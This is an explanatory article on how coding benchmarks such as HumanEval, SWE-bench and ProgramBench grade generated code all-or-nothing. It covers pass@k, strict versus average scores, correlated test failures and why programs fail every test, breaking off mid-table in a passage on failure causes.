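# All-or-nothing grading of generated code: why many scores are zero and how the tests shape the result

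## How tests turn a program into a score

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 200 programming tasks. Every model scored zero, although 207 of the roughly 1,800 programs they wrote passed at least 75% of their tests.

Many scores are zero because most coding benchmarks count a task as solved only if the model's code passes every test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and on a coding benchmark each task requires the model to write a program or change an existing one. A script grades the code, without human review, by running it against the task's *test suite*. The suite is made up of *test cases*, each of which pairs one input or action with a condition on what the program should do in response. A model can read or run *visible tests* while it works, but the score usually depends on *hidden tests*, which it cannot see. Benchmark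 designers confirm that a suite can be passed by running it on a *reference solution*, a program or code change written by a human.

### One function, from prompt to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public Python code, and HumanEval, a benchmark for grading it. One HumanEval task is to write a Python function, `is_prime(n)`, that returns True for a prime number and False for any other. The prompt contains the function's first line and a docstring, which is a note describing what the function does. This docstring includes seven examples, such as 6 giving False and 101 giving True. The model continues from there. It would otherwise go on to write more functions, so the researchers cut off the output as soon as a new line begins with `def`, `class` or one of three other markers.

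Here is one of the eight continuations the paper prints for this task. The comments after the # signs are explanations that the model did not write.

```python
def is_prime(n):
    for i in range(2, n):   # try 2, 3, ... up to n - 1
        if n % i == 0:      # i divides n exactly
            return False
    return True             # nothing divided n
```

The code then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. This is a precaution, since generated programs are often wrong and a model trained on public code may have learned from malicious code too. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox that keeps programs from altering the host machine, with a firewall that blocks network connections the experiment does not need. Graders commonly set a time limit as well. In a separate experiment on contest problems in the same paper, the limit was three seconds, and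 a correct program that took longer did not count as passing.

Inside the sandbox a script calls the function once per test case and compares the answer with the expected one. Suppose that the test suite consists of five of the docstring's examples:

| Input | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | False | False | pass |
| 11 | True | True | pass |
| 101 | True | True | pass |
| 4 | False | False | pass |
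| 1 | False | True | fail |

When n is 1, there are no numbers from 2 up to n − 1, so the loop never runs and the function returns True, although 1 is not prime. A first line returning False for anything below 2 would have fixed this. The program passes four of the five test cases, but Chen and colleagues mark it wrong and the task counts as unsolved. The input it fails on was an example in the prompt. Another of the eight completions consists of a to-do comment and the statement `pass`, which does nothing. It fails all five test cases and gets the same mark.

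### Why graders run the code

Running programs is more trouble than comparing text, and for years researchers mostly graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference answer. They used either exact match or BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what goes wrong. If `b` is a true-or-false variable, `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing, but an exact-match grader marks one wrong when the reference answer uses the other.

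Their own task was to turn line-by-line pseudocode into working C++. They accepted a program only if it compiled and passed every public and hidden test case. One of their sorting exercises has five public test cases and eight hidden ones. The score was the share of exercises for which a system produced an accepted program within B trials, where a trial meant compiling one candidate and running it on the public test cases. The 2019 score therefore already had both parts of the later convention, all-or-nothing grading of each program and the option of several tries.

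Chen and colleagues tested whether right programs still tend to look more like the reference than wrong ones do, despite differences of spelling like the one in `if (b)`. They computed BLEU scores for Codex's HumanEval programs against the reference solutions and plotted right and wrong programs separately. The two distributions overlapped heavily, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones, so no BLEU cut-off would have separated the two groups.

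BLEU scores can also be misleading about whole models. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 Python problems from contest and practice sites and graded several models with both BLEU and tests. On the two harder difficulty levels, a small version of GPT-2 got higher BLEU scores than GPT-Neo, a much larger model that passed more of the tests at every level. GPT-Neo's BLEU scores also rose as the problems got harder, while its share of passed tests fell.

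*Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) still reports two text-similarity scores, but as complements to a test-based measure, because correct programs can differ in wording. Chen and colleagues also argued for tests on the grounds that human developers already judge code this way. A team usually accepts new code only once it passes the team's tests. This is a fair argument, though a team can also read the code before accepting it, which a benchmark script cannot do.

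### HumanEval, and two ways to add up the results

HumanEval contains 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The researchers wrote every problem by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains solutions to many published exercises. They found more than ten public repositories with answers to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Most HumanEval problems are short, and some are about as hard as an easy job interview question. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, the general-purpose model it was developed from, solved none.

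The benchmark is small and old, but its grading method is still used. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) adopts the same measure and calls it standard practice.

To go from single verdicts to a score for a whole benchmark takes some notation, which here follows Hendrycks and colleagues with small changes. Let there be P tasks, and let task p have C<sub>p</sub> test cases. Write r<sub>p,c</sub> = 1 if the model's program for task p passes test case c, and 0 if it fails. The *strict score* is

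$$\text{strict score}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\;\prod_{c=1}^{C_p} r_{p,c}$$

Each task's score is the product of its test results, where a pass is 1 and a failure is 0, so a single failed test makes the task's score 0. The strict score is the share of tasks on which every test passes. Other names for it in papers are strict accuracy and percent resolved.

The alternative replaces the product with a mean. The *pass fraction* of task p, written f<sub>p</sub>, is the share of its tests that the program passes:

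$$f_p=\frac{r_{p,1}+r_{p,2}+\dots+r_{p,C_p}}{C_p}$$

The *average pass fraction* is the mean of these fractions over all the tasks:

$$\text{average pass fraction}=\frac{f_1+f_2+\dots+f_P}{P}$$

Hendrycks and colleagues call it the test case average.

Take a toy benchmark of four tasks, with the `is_prime` program from above as task B:

| Task | Tests | Passed | Product | Pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
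| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| C | 20 | 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| D | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The strict score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25%. For the same four programs, the average pass fraction is (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.95 + 0.00) / 4, or 68.75%. This average counts every task equally, however many tests it has. Pooling all 100 test cases instead would give 28 passes, or 28%, because task D has so many of them. Without further detail, "passed 28% of tests" can mean either the average pass fraction or the pooled pass rate.

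The strict score can never exceed the average pass fraction. A program that passes all of its tests adds 1 to both sums, and a program that fails any test adds 0 to the strict sum but may still add a fraction to the other. The two scores are equal only when every program passes either all of its tests or none.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to report the strict score, the average share of tests passed, or both. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both. They reasoned that a finished program should handle corner cases too, but that the strict score might hide real improvement in the models of 2021. They expected later work to drop the average once models were good enough. Chen and colleagues dropped it immediately. They understood the average as only a way to steady the measurements while strict scores were so low. Five years later, ProgramBench reports both again. Yang and colleagues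 treat the strict score as the main result and provide the share of tests passed for comparing models.

### Several attempts, each graded all-or-nothing

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can write different programs from the same prompt. This makes a score based on one attempt per task noisy. To account for this, researchers usually report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test.

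The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k programs and see whether any of them passes, but the result swings a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of programs for each task (200 in their experiments), counted the number c that passed every test, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then averaged over tasks. The bottom of the fraction is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. The top is the number of ways to choose k programs that all failed. The fraction is thus the chance that a random handful of k contains no success.

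For example, three of the eight `is_prime` completions are right and five are wrong, so n = 8 and c = 3. Pass@1 is 3/8. For k = 2, 10 of the 28 possible pairs contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64. Pass@6 is exactly 1, because with only five failures, any six completions must include a correct one.

The formula is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true value. If each program passes independently with probability p, then k programs picked at random from the n samples are also independent, and they all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. Chen and colleagues show that estimating p as c/n and computing 1 − (1 − c/n)<sup>k</sup> gives a result that is too low on average. That calculation, which gives 0.61 here, treats the picks as though the same program could be picked twice.

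More attempts can raise a score substantially. The largest Codex model's score rose from 28.8% at k = 1 to 72.3% at k = 100. On one HumanEval problem in the paper, a single sample has a 0.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples passes is about 39%. To benefit from the extra samples, someone must know which one is correct. A further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of HumanEval problems when the researchers used the tests to choose from 100 samples per problem, but 44.5% when they submitted only the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability.

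Pass@k allows k attempts, but c counts only the programs that pass every test. Four of the five failed `is_prime` completions lack only the check for numbers below 2, but the formula treats them the same as the to-do comment.

Some later work tries to get partial credit from the formula by using n for the number of test cases in a single submission. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls this a "category error" because the formula assumes that the n items are independent attempts. Used this way, the formula can give a wrong program a perfect score. Our faulty `is_prime` program passes four of five test cases, so n = 5 and c = 4, and with k = 2 the formula gives 1.

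### Grading a change to existing code

In a HumanEval task, a model writes code almost from scratch. Much of a programmer's work is changing existing code, and grading these changes takes two sets of tests because a fix in one place can break something else.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, typically a bug report or feature request, that a developer resolved by changing the code. That change is the reference solution, and the developer also added or changed tests. The researchers ran those tests before and after applying the reference solution. Tests that failed before and passed after became the *fail-to-pass* tests, which check whether the issue is fixed. Tests that passed both times became the *pass-to-pass* tests, which check that everything else still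 works.

The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it sees none of the tests. It answers with a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. A script then does the following:

1. It restores the project to its state before the fix and installs it.
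2. It adds the developer's tests.
3. It applies the model's patch, and if the patch is malformed it tries once to repair it.
4. It runs the tests and looks up the result of every test on the two lists.

A patch that still does not apply scores 0, and a test missing from the output counts as failed. The task is resolved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, describes success on SWE-bench similarly and lists successors that extend the format to other programming languages, issues with images and longer tasks.

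One task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, shows how the lists are used. A user had reported that a regression routine crashed when its input consisted of true-or-false values. One fail-to-pass test runs the routine on such values, and nine pass-to-pass tests check its other behaviour. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, wrote a patch that first converts the values to ordinary numbers. All ten tests passed, so the task counted as resolved. Jimenez and colleagues thought the patch clumsier than the developers' own fix, which used an option the library already had, but the score does not reflect that difference.

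The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. This makes the fraction of tests passed nearly useless as a score for these tasks. With those numbers, a patch that changed nothing would pass 51 of 52 tests, or 98%, without fixing the bug.

Looking at the two lists separately is more informative, and the SWE-bench paper does this for the patches that applied cleanly. When the researchers showed Claude 2 the files that needed editing, 1,078 of its patches applied, and 110 of those resolved their task. The other 968 all scored zero. Of these, 26 fixed the issue but broke something else, 15 partly fixed the issue and broke nothing, and 20 partly fixed it and broke something. The remaining 907 made no fail-to-pass test pass, and 436 of those also broke code that had worked before.

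## Why a program that passes most tests still scores zero

All-or-nothing grading gets harsher as test suites grow. A program with a 99% chance of passing each test will usually pass a suite of eight tests but almost never pass one of several hundred. The size of the effect depends on whether a program's failures are scattered across the tests or come in groups.

### The product rule

Suppose that a program passes each test with probability p, and that its result on one test has no bearing on its result on another. The tests are then independent. The chance of passing two of them is p × p, the chance of passing three is p × p × p, and the chance of passing all n is

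$$p^{\,n}$$

If every task in a benchmark is like this, p<sup>n</sup> is also the strict score that one should expect.

The median ProgramBench task has 770 tests. With p = 0.99, the chance of passing all of them is about 0.0004, or one task in 2,300. With p = 0.999, it is about 0.46. The table compares these chances with those for eight tests, about the HumanEval average, and for 52 tests, typical of SWE-bench.

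| Chance of passing each test | 8 tests | 52 tests | 770 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 43% | 0.4% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 59% | 0.04% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% | 46% |

A program that passes each test with probability p = 0.99 fails 7.7 of 770 tests on average, so it is very unlikely to pass them all. At p = 0.999 it fails 0.77 on average, and passing them all is not unusual. When p is close to 1, the chance of passing all n tests, p<sup>n</sup>, is close to e<sup>−n(1−p)</sup>, where n(1 − p) is the expected number of failures. For at least an even chance of solving the task, the expected number of failures has to be about 0.69 or lower, however large the suite is. With 770 tests, that requires a p of at least 0.9991.

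The average pass fraction equals p, so it rises only from 99% to 99.9% while the strict score rises from 0.04% to 46%. On a chart of scores over time, steady improvement on individual tests could therefore look like a sudden jump in ability.

### Tests that fail together

These figures are too pessimistic because real tests are not independent. One of Yang and colleagues' tests for DuckDB, a database program, writes a table with two people to a file, loads the file with the command `.import`, and asks for the names of people whose value is above 150. The answer should contain Bob but not Alice. A rewrite of DuckDB without a working `.import` fails this test and every other test that loads its data the same way, so fifty such tests carry less risk of a failure than fifty independent ones would.

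A better model groups the tests by behaviour. Suppose the 770 tests fall into 40 equal clusters of about 19 tests, and each cluster checks one behaviour. The program passes every test in a cluster if the behaviour works and fails every one if it doesn't. Let q be the chance that a given behaviour works, and assume the behaviours are independent. The program now has to get 40 behaviours right, so the expected strict score is q<sup>40</sup>. The average pass fraction is q.

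| Chance that each behaviour works | Average pass fraction | Strict score, 40 clusters | Strict score, 770 independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 1.5% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 13% | practically 0 |
| 0.98 | 98% | 45% | 0.00002% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 67% | 0.04% |

Clustering makes the all-or-nothing score much higher than it would otherwise be, but when the average fraction of tests passed drops from 99% to 90%, the score still falls from 67% to 1.5%.

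In the row for 0.95, about 13% of programs have no broken behaviour, 27% have exactly one and 28% have exactly two. A program with one broken behaviour passes 97.5% of its tests, and a program with two passes 95%. So about 68% of the programs pass at least 95% of their tests, the threshold for "almost resolved" in ProgramBench, but only 13% count as solved. Most of the programs that score zero in this example have only one or two broken behaviours.

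The strict score depends on how many distinct behaviours the tests cover. Adding a hundred tests to an existing cluster doesn't change it, but adding tests for new behaviours lowers it. If every behaviour has the same chance of passing, doubling the number of behaviours squares the score. With a 0.98 chance for each, the strict score is 82% for ten behaviours, 45% for 40 and 20% for 80.

### Weak spots, and how failures are spread over tasks

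The table gives every behaviour the same chance of working, but in real programs some behaviours are more likely to fail than others. The strict score cannot exceed the chance that the weakest behaviour works. Suppose that 39 behaviours each work with probability 0.999 and the last one works with probability 0.3. The average pass fraction is 98.2%, but the strict score is 29%. If all 40 behaviours had the same average chance of working, the strict score would be 47%. Raising the weak behaviour from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the strict score to 87% but adds only 1.5 percentage points to the average pass fraction.

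Under all-or-nothing grading, a program that fails the tests for one behaviour scores zero, whether there is one such test or 200. On one task in Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark similar to ProgramBench, the best programs passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and so did not strictly solve it.

A benchmark's strict score also depends on how a model's failures are distributed over the tasks. Here are the pass fractions of two invented models on five tasks:

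| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 100% | 92% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% |
| 5 | 50% | 85% |
| Average pass fraction | 90% | 90% |
| Strict score | 80% | 0% |

Models A and B pass the same share of tests on average, but model A's failures are all in one task, while model B fails a few tests in every task. Under all-or-nothing grading, model A scores zero on only that one task and model B scores zero on all of them. Model B still isn't clearly worse at programming, since its worst program passes far more tests than model A's worst.

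This pattern appears faintly in the ProgramBench results. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher average pass fraction than Claude Opus 4.7 (52.0% against 51.2%), but fewer "almost resolved" tasks (2.5% against 3.0%, or five against six of the 200 tasks). A difference of one task is far too small to rank the two models, but it shows that the order can flip when a threshold replaces an average.

### What pass matrices show

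The 40 above is an invented figure. Researchers measure how strongly tests cluster by running many programs on the same tests and recording the results in a pass matrix, a grid with one row per program and one column per test. If two columns are identical, the two tests have agreed on every program so far, so one of them is redundant.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built such matrices from wrong submissions to programming contests. They write 1 for a failed test and 0 for a passed one, and give this small example:

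| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so the results of those two tests determine the third. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of columns left after discarding, one at a time, each column that is a weighted sum of the remaining ones. Here it is 3. If tests came in perfect clusters, the rank could not exceed the number of clusters, so it is a rough count of the separate things a suite checks. Tests 3 and 4 alone would reject all four programs, so two tests are enough for an all-or-nothing verdict in this example.

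TC-Bench, the benchmark that Luo and colleagues built this way, has 877 problems. For each problem they kept as many wrong programs as the rank of its matrix, 9,347 in total, so the average rank is about 10.7. In 100 problems they examined more closely, most ranks were below 20 and some were near 30. These ranks are small compared with 770, but a low rank does not prove redundancy, because a problem with ten tests cannot have a rank above ten.

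Sliding Window, a problem the paper works through in detail, has ten tests. The program gets a long list of numbers and has to report the smallest and largest value in each stretch of a given length. Luo and colleagues started with 96 wrong programs and reduced them to eight basic patterns of failure. For the programs left after filtering, two of the ten tests are superfluous, because tests 1 and 2 always agree and no program fails test 5. The other eight all add information. This suite is therefore much less redundant than the cluster model assumes for a suite of 770 tests.

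Three of the eight programs show how mistakes turn into failed tests:

| Mistake | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Two steps in the wrong order, so each stretch leaves out its newest number | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Too little memory for the queue of candidate values | 8, 9 |
| Too little memory for the input list | 7 |

A single mistake makes the first program fail eight tests and the third program fail one. Swapping two steps would repair the first program, so its pass fraction of 20%, compared with 90% for the third, doesn't mean it is a much worse attempt. The two memory mistakes are of the same kind but cause no failed tests in common. In C++, the language of these programs, writing past the end of an array does not always cause a visible error, so no distinct group of tests checks for "enough memory".

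TC-Bench probably understates how much failures cluster. Luo and colleagues first removed every problem with a test that all the wrong programs failed, and every program that failed more than 80% of its tests. They then computed the ranks of the remaining matrices and dropped every problem with a rank below 5. These filters make sense for building a hard benchmark to compare methods of writing tests, but they remove programs that fail nearly everything, which are the clearest cases of tests failing together. Contest problems also require only one short algorithm, so their ranks are little help in estimating the number of separate behaviours in a program like DuckDB.

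The same researchers had language models write new tests for the TC-Bench problems, starting with as many tests as the problem's rank and going up to five times as many. Doubling the number increased the share of wrong programs rejected the most, and from three times onward the share mostly levelled off. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with randomly chosen inputs. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random tests per problem rejected about 83% of the wrong human submissions, and more random tests added little.

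Ma and colleagues also counted the distinct patterns of errors that the tests expose and divided by the number of tests. On 101 AtCoder problems with 40 tests each, the ratio was about 54% for LiveCodeBench, an established benchmark of contest problems, or about 21 distinct patterns among 40 tests. For tests that the researchers generated using people's correct and incorrect submissions, it was about 97%. Redundancy therefore depends a good deal on how the tests are written. Even a ratio of 97% doesn't mean the tests are independent, because two tests can differ on one program and agree on all the rest.

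Deleting tests is a more direct check. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports an experiment on 500 AtCoder problems that measured precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. When the researchers deleted 60% of the official tests at random, precision fell by only 0.63%. It fell by 5.94% when they did the same with their own, less redundant tests. Most of the deleted official tests had been rejecting programs that other tests also rejected. This fits the cluster model, but it would also happen without clusters if most wrong programs failed half their tests at random, since a handful of tests would then reject almost all of them.

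### Where the cluster model breaks down

Ma and colleagues describe redundancy with a formula from survey statistics. Let ρ be the average correlation between two tests' results, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. For n independent tests, each with probability p of passing, the variance of the number of passes is np(1 − p). Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each test shares some of its variation with the n − 1 others. Dividing n by the same factor gives an effective number of tests, meaning the number of independent tests whose average result would vary just as much:

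$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The 40 invented clusters fit this formula. Tests in the same cluster always agree and tests in different clusters are unrelated, so ρ is the share of pairs in the same cluster, about 0.024. With n = 770, the effective number of tests is only 40, even though a correlation this small would be hard to notice in any one pair. Adding more tests with the same average correlation would barely raise this number, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 42 here.

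Predicting the strict score generally requires knowing which tests fail together, not just ρ. Suppose that about once in 2,000 attempts a program crashes and fails everything, and that otherwise it passes each of 770 tests independently with probability 0.9805. The average pass fraction is 98% and the average correlation is 0.024, the same as for the 40 clusters with q = 0.98. But the strict score is about 0.00003%, compared with 45% for the clusters. Ma and colleagues present their formula as an approximation and use it to explain why the detection of wrong programs levels off.

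Some recent work still assumes independence. *ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to pick the best of many candidate programs when some of the tests may be wrong. Its proofs assume that results on different tests are independent among correct programs and among incorrect ones. Item response theory, a family of statistical models for exam answers, makes a similar assumption about people of equal ability. For incorrect programs, independence is hard to believe. In the Sliding Window matrix, every basic program that fails test 1 also fails test 2.

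The method still works well. On HumanEval, its first choice was correct for 84.15% of problems, 3.66 percentage points more than when the researchers just counted how many tests each candidate passed. A rough model of the tests can be good enough for ranking candidates, but a strict score is more sensitive to the model's errors because it depends on the chance that every test passes at once.

The cluster model puts each test in exactly one cluster, but the DuckDB test needs three behaviours to work: loading a file, filtering rows and printing the result. The model also treats behaviours as independent, and the spread of ProgramBench scores suggests that they are not. Yang and colleagues found a median pass fraction of 32% over all programs, with about 18% of programs between 0% and 5%. If 40 independent behaviours each worked with probability 0.32, only about four programs in 100,000 would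 score that low. Even with the 15.9% average of GPT-5 mini, the weakest language model, the same calculation gives only about 4% of programs.

Some of this gap comes from differences between tasks. Opus 4.6 averaged 73.9% on the tasks the researchers classed as easy and 24.7% on the hard ones. Behaviours within a single program also depend on each other. A database that cannot read a query will get every kind of query wrong, and a program that doesn't start has no working behaviours.

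## Why some programs fail every test

A program that fails one of 770 tests gets the same strict score as a program that fails all 770, but the two seldom fail for the same kind of reason. If a program had even a 1% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would fail all 770 only about once in 2,300 attempts. So when a program fails every test, the likely cause is a single fault that affects them all, such as a file that doesn't compile. The fault can be tiny, and the model isn't always responsible for it.

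The table lists the possible faults in the order a grading script reaches them. The test runner is the program that runs the tests and prints the results.

| Stage | What the runner typically reports | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting code from the answer | Syntax or compile error | Model's formatting, or the extraction script |
| Parsing or building the code | Syntax or compile error | Model |
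| Loading libraries and other files | Import error | Model, or the grading environment |
| Loading the test files | Import error, before any test starts | Model if the task gives the names, otherwise the task text or tests |
| Starting the program | Runtime error in every test | Usually the model |
| Comparing the output | Wrong answer | Model if the task states the format, otherwise the task text or tests |
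| Finishing in time | Time limit exceeded | Model, or a limit that is too tight |
| Solving the right problem | Wrong answer, often in only some tests | Model, or an ambiguous task text |

### Before any test runs

Chat models usually put their code in a marked block inside a longer answer, so a script has to extract it. Jha and Jha (2026), in *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, used text-search patterns to do this for answers to 315 Codeforces problems. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for code only, it solved 196 problems, and 9 of its answers failed to compile. When they asked for a plan and a proof before the code, it solved 200, but 31 answers failed to compile.

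Jha and Jha blame the formatting of the longer answers. Their limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) per answer could also be responsible, because a long proof leaves less room for the program. Of the answers that did compile, 64% were correct without a plan and 70% with one. Planning may thus have helped more than the totals show, unless the answers that failed to compile were mostly to hard problems. A human reader might have found a working program in some of those 31 answers, but they all count as failures.

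Once the script has the code, a single bad line can make the program fail every test. *InteractBench* (2026), a benchmark of contest problems in which the program exchanges messages with a judge, gives an example from the model Qwen3-32B. The task required the program to flush its output after each line, which means sending the text immediately instead of storing it. The model's C++ code tried to flush the input as well. C++ input streams have no flush operation, so the compiler stopped with an error and the program never ran.

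Python checks only a program's syntax before running it, so a program that uses a library without importing it crashes when execution reaches that line. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which tested six models in five programming languages, lists missing imports among the common, easily avoidable errors. The same mistake can count as a compile error in one language and a runtime error in another, which makes failure statistics hard to compare across languages. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) describes this difference for tests that use a function that doesn't exist yet. Java gives a build error, which the paper counts as a test failure, while Python typically gives a runtime error.

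Larger programs consist of many files that import code from one another. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents write whole code repositories, attributes a significant portion of the failures to import errors. One typical cause is a missing `__init__.py`, a file that marks a folder as a Python package. The tests then can't load the code in the folder, even if its logic is sound.

Python prints much the same message when the grading environment lacks a library, but in that case the benchmark is at fault. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a method for building benchmarks automatically, checks for this. It accepts an environment if tests fail because of bugs, but rebuilds it if they fail because of missing system libraries or a syntax error in the test setup.

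### pylint-4551: a valid fix that never gets tested

Import errors can also come from the tests themselves, as in pylint-4551. This task is from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software engineers reviewed for OpenAI. OpenAI published the case after a later audit of the tasks.

Pylint is a tool that checks Python code. It comes with a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in which a programmer states what type a value should have, and gave this example:

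```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

The hint `a: str` means that `a` should be a string. The user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`, but it didn't. The task is only to fix this, and the text doesn't specify how to organise the fix or what to call any new function.

Pylint's developers wrote a new function named `get_annotation` as part of their solution. They also changed the tests, and one test file now contains this line:

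```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Suppose that a model writes a fix that reads the hint correctly, but puts the work in a function called `read_type_hint`. Pyreverse now draws the right diagram. The grading then goes as follows:

1. The script adds the developers' test files to the project and applies the model's patch.
2. The test runner, pytest, loads each test file to find out which tests it contains. Pytest calls this step collection.
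3. At line 32 of `tests/unittest_pyreverse_writer.py`, Python looks for `get_annotation` in pyreverse's `utils.py` and doesn't find it.
4. Python raises an `ImportError`. Pytest reports an error in collecting the file and runs none of its tests.
5. The grading script finds no results for those tests and counts them as failed.

The task counts as unresolved, although not one test in the file has checked the model's work.

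The missing name probably also affects tests that have nothing to do with type hints. Before the developers' fix, `get_annotation` didn't exist, so the new test file couldn't load and every test in it failed. Every test in the file that passed after the fix would therefore count as a fail-to-pass test. A model that picks another name fails them all, just like a model that submits an empty patch.

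The fault lies with the task text and the tests. A sentence listing the functions that the tests import would have prevented the failure. Running the code before submitting doesn't help, because the model can only run the old version of the test file, which doesn't need the new function. A model can get past the import only by guessing the name or by remembering pylint's code from its training. According to OpenAI, many valid solutions fail this way.

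### When the tests do run

A program can load properly and still crash in every test. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) classified wrong HumanEval solutions from six models and compared those that failed every test with those that failed only some. Most programs with an undefined name failed every test, because an undefined name on the program's main path stops it on every input, even if the fix is a one-word correction. Of the programs with an error in an `if` statement, 82% failed only some tests, because a wrong condition affects only certain inputs.

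A server program has to start before a test can send it anything. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark in which models write small web services, separately reports the share of services that start, so readers can distinguish services that never started from those that gave wrong answers.

A program can also fail every test by computing the right answer but printing it in the wrong form. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LiveCodeBench, problem 3736. The task required answers in quotation marks, such as "23", but the models returned only the digits. That omission can fail every test, and most graders report it as "wrong answer", the same verdict they give a bad algorithm. *InteractBench* has a separate verdict for format errors.

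Here the model was at fault, since the task required a particular format. Fault is less clear in BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 difficult tasks that use external libraries. Sharifloo and colleagues found that some of its task descriptions didn't specify details, such as the column names of an output file, even though the tests accepted only certain choices.

A time limit usually makes a program fail some tests, not all of them. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) grades programs on small cases, edge cases and very large cases. A slow but correct program could pass the small cases and run out of time on the large ones. It would fail every test only if it looped forever, started very slowly or exceeded a limit on the whole suite. The researchers also checked whether their time limit was too tight. Making it ten times as long raised accuracy on NP-complete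 problems, which have no known fast general algorithm, only from 28.5% to 31.9%.

A program that solves the wrong problem often passes some tests by luck. In HumanEval's task 132, the program must determine whether some of the square brackets in a string, kept in their original order, form a balanced string in which one pair sits inside another. All six models in the study by Sharifloo and colleagues treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance. Because the answer is only yes or no, even a function for the wrong problem will be right on some inputs. In a more extreme case from the 2024 study of HumanEval errors, a function was supposed to recognise products of three primes, but the model InCoder wrote one that checks whether a number is below 100 and divisible by 3. It gives the right answer for 5, 10 and 30.

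Newer models don't seem to misread problems often. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, had an expert examine 22 solution plans by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Only one got crucial details of the problem wrong, by adding a constraint that the task didn't contain. The sample is small and comes from a single contest, but a larger experiment in the same paper supports this. When the researchers gave 19 models an expert's explanation of how to solve each problem, the average share of solved problems rose from 23.2% to 37.7%. Most of the failures remained even though the models had a correct reading of the problem and a method that would solve it.

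### How often it happens

Total failure is still common on large programs. In *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to rebuild 522 popular Python packages from their public interfaces. They graded each rebuilt package with the original's tests. A model had up to five attempts at each module and saw test results between attempts. A task scores zero if the package passes no more tests than an empty one would, or if the run produces no valid result.

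The model with the best average score, GPT-5.6-terra, scored zero on 41.0% of the tasks. The mean over all 13 models was 60.7%, and the highest rate was 76.8%, for Nemotron-Super-3-120B. Jin and colleagues sorted GPT-5.6-terra's 214 zeros by cause:

| Cause | Tasks | Share of zeros | Fault, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules never written | 84 | 39% | Model and its agent software |
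| Import error or mismatched interface when the tests load | 61 | 29% | Model and its agent software |
| Problem with the environment or dependencies | 35 | 16% | Grading setup |
| Attempts used up, tests still failing | 34 | 16% | Model and its agent software |

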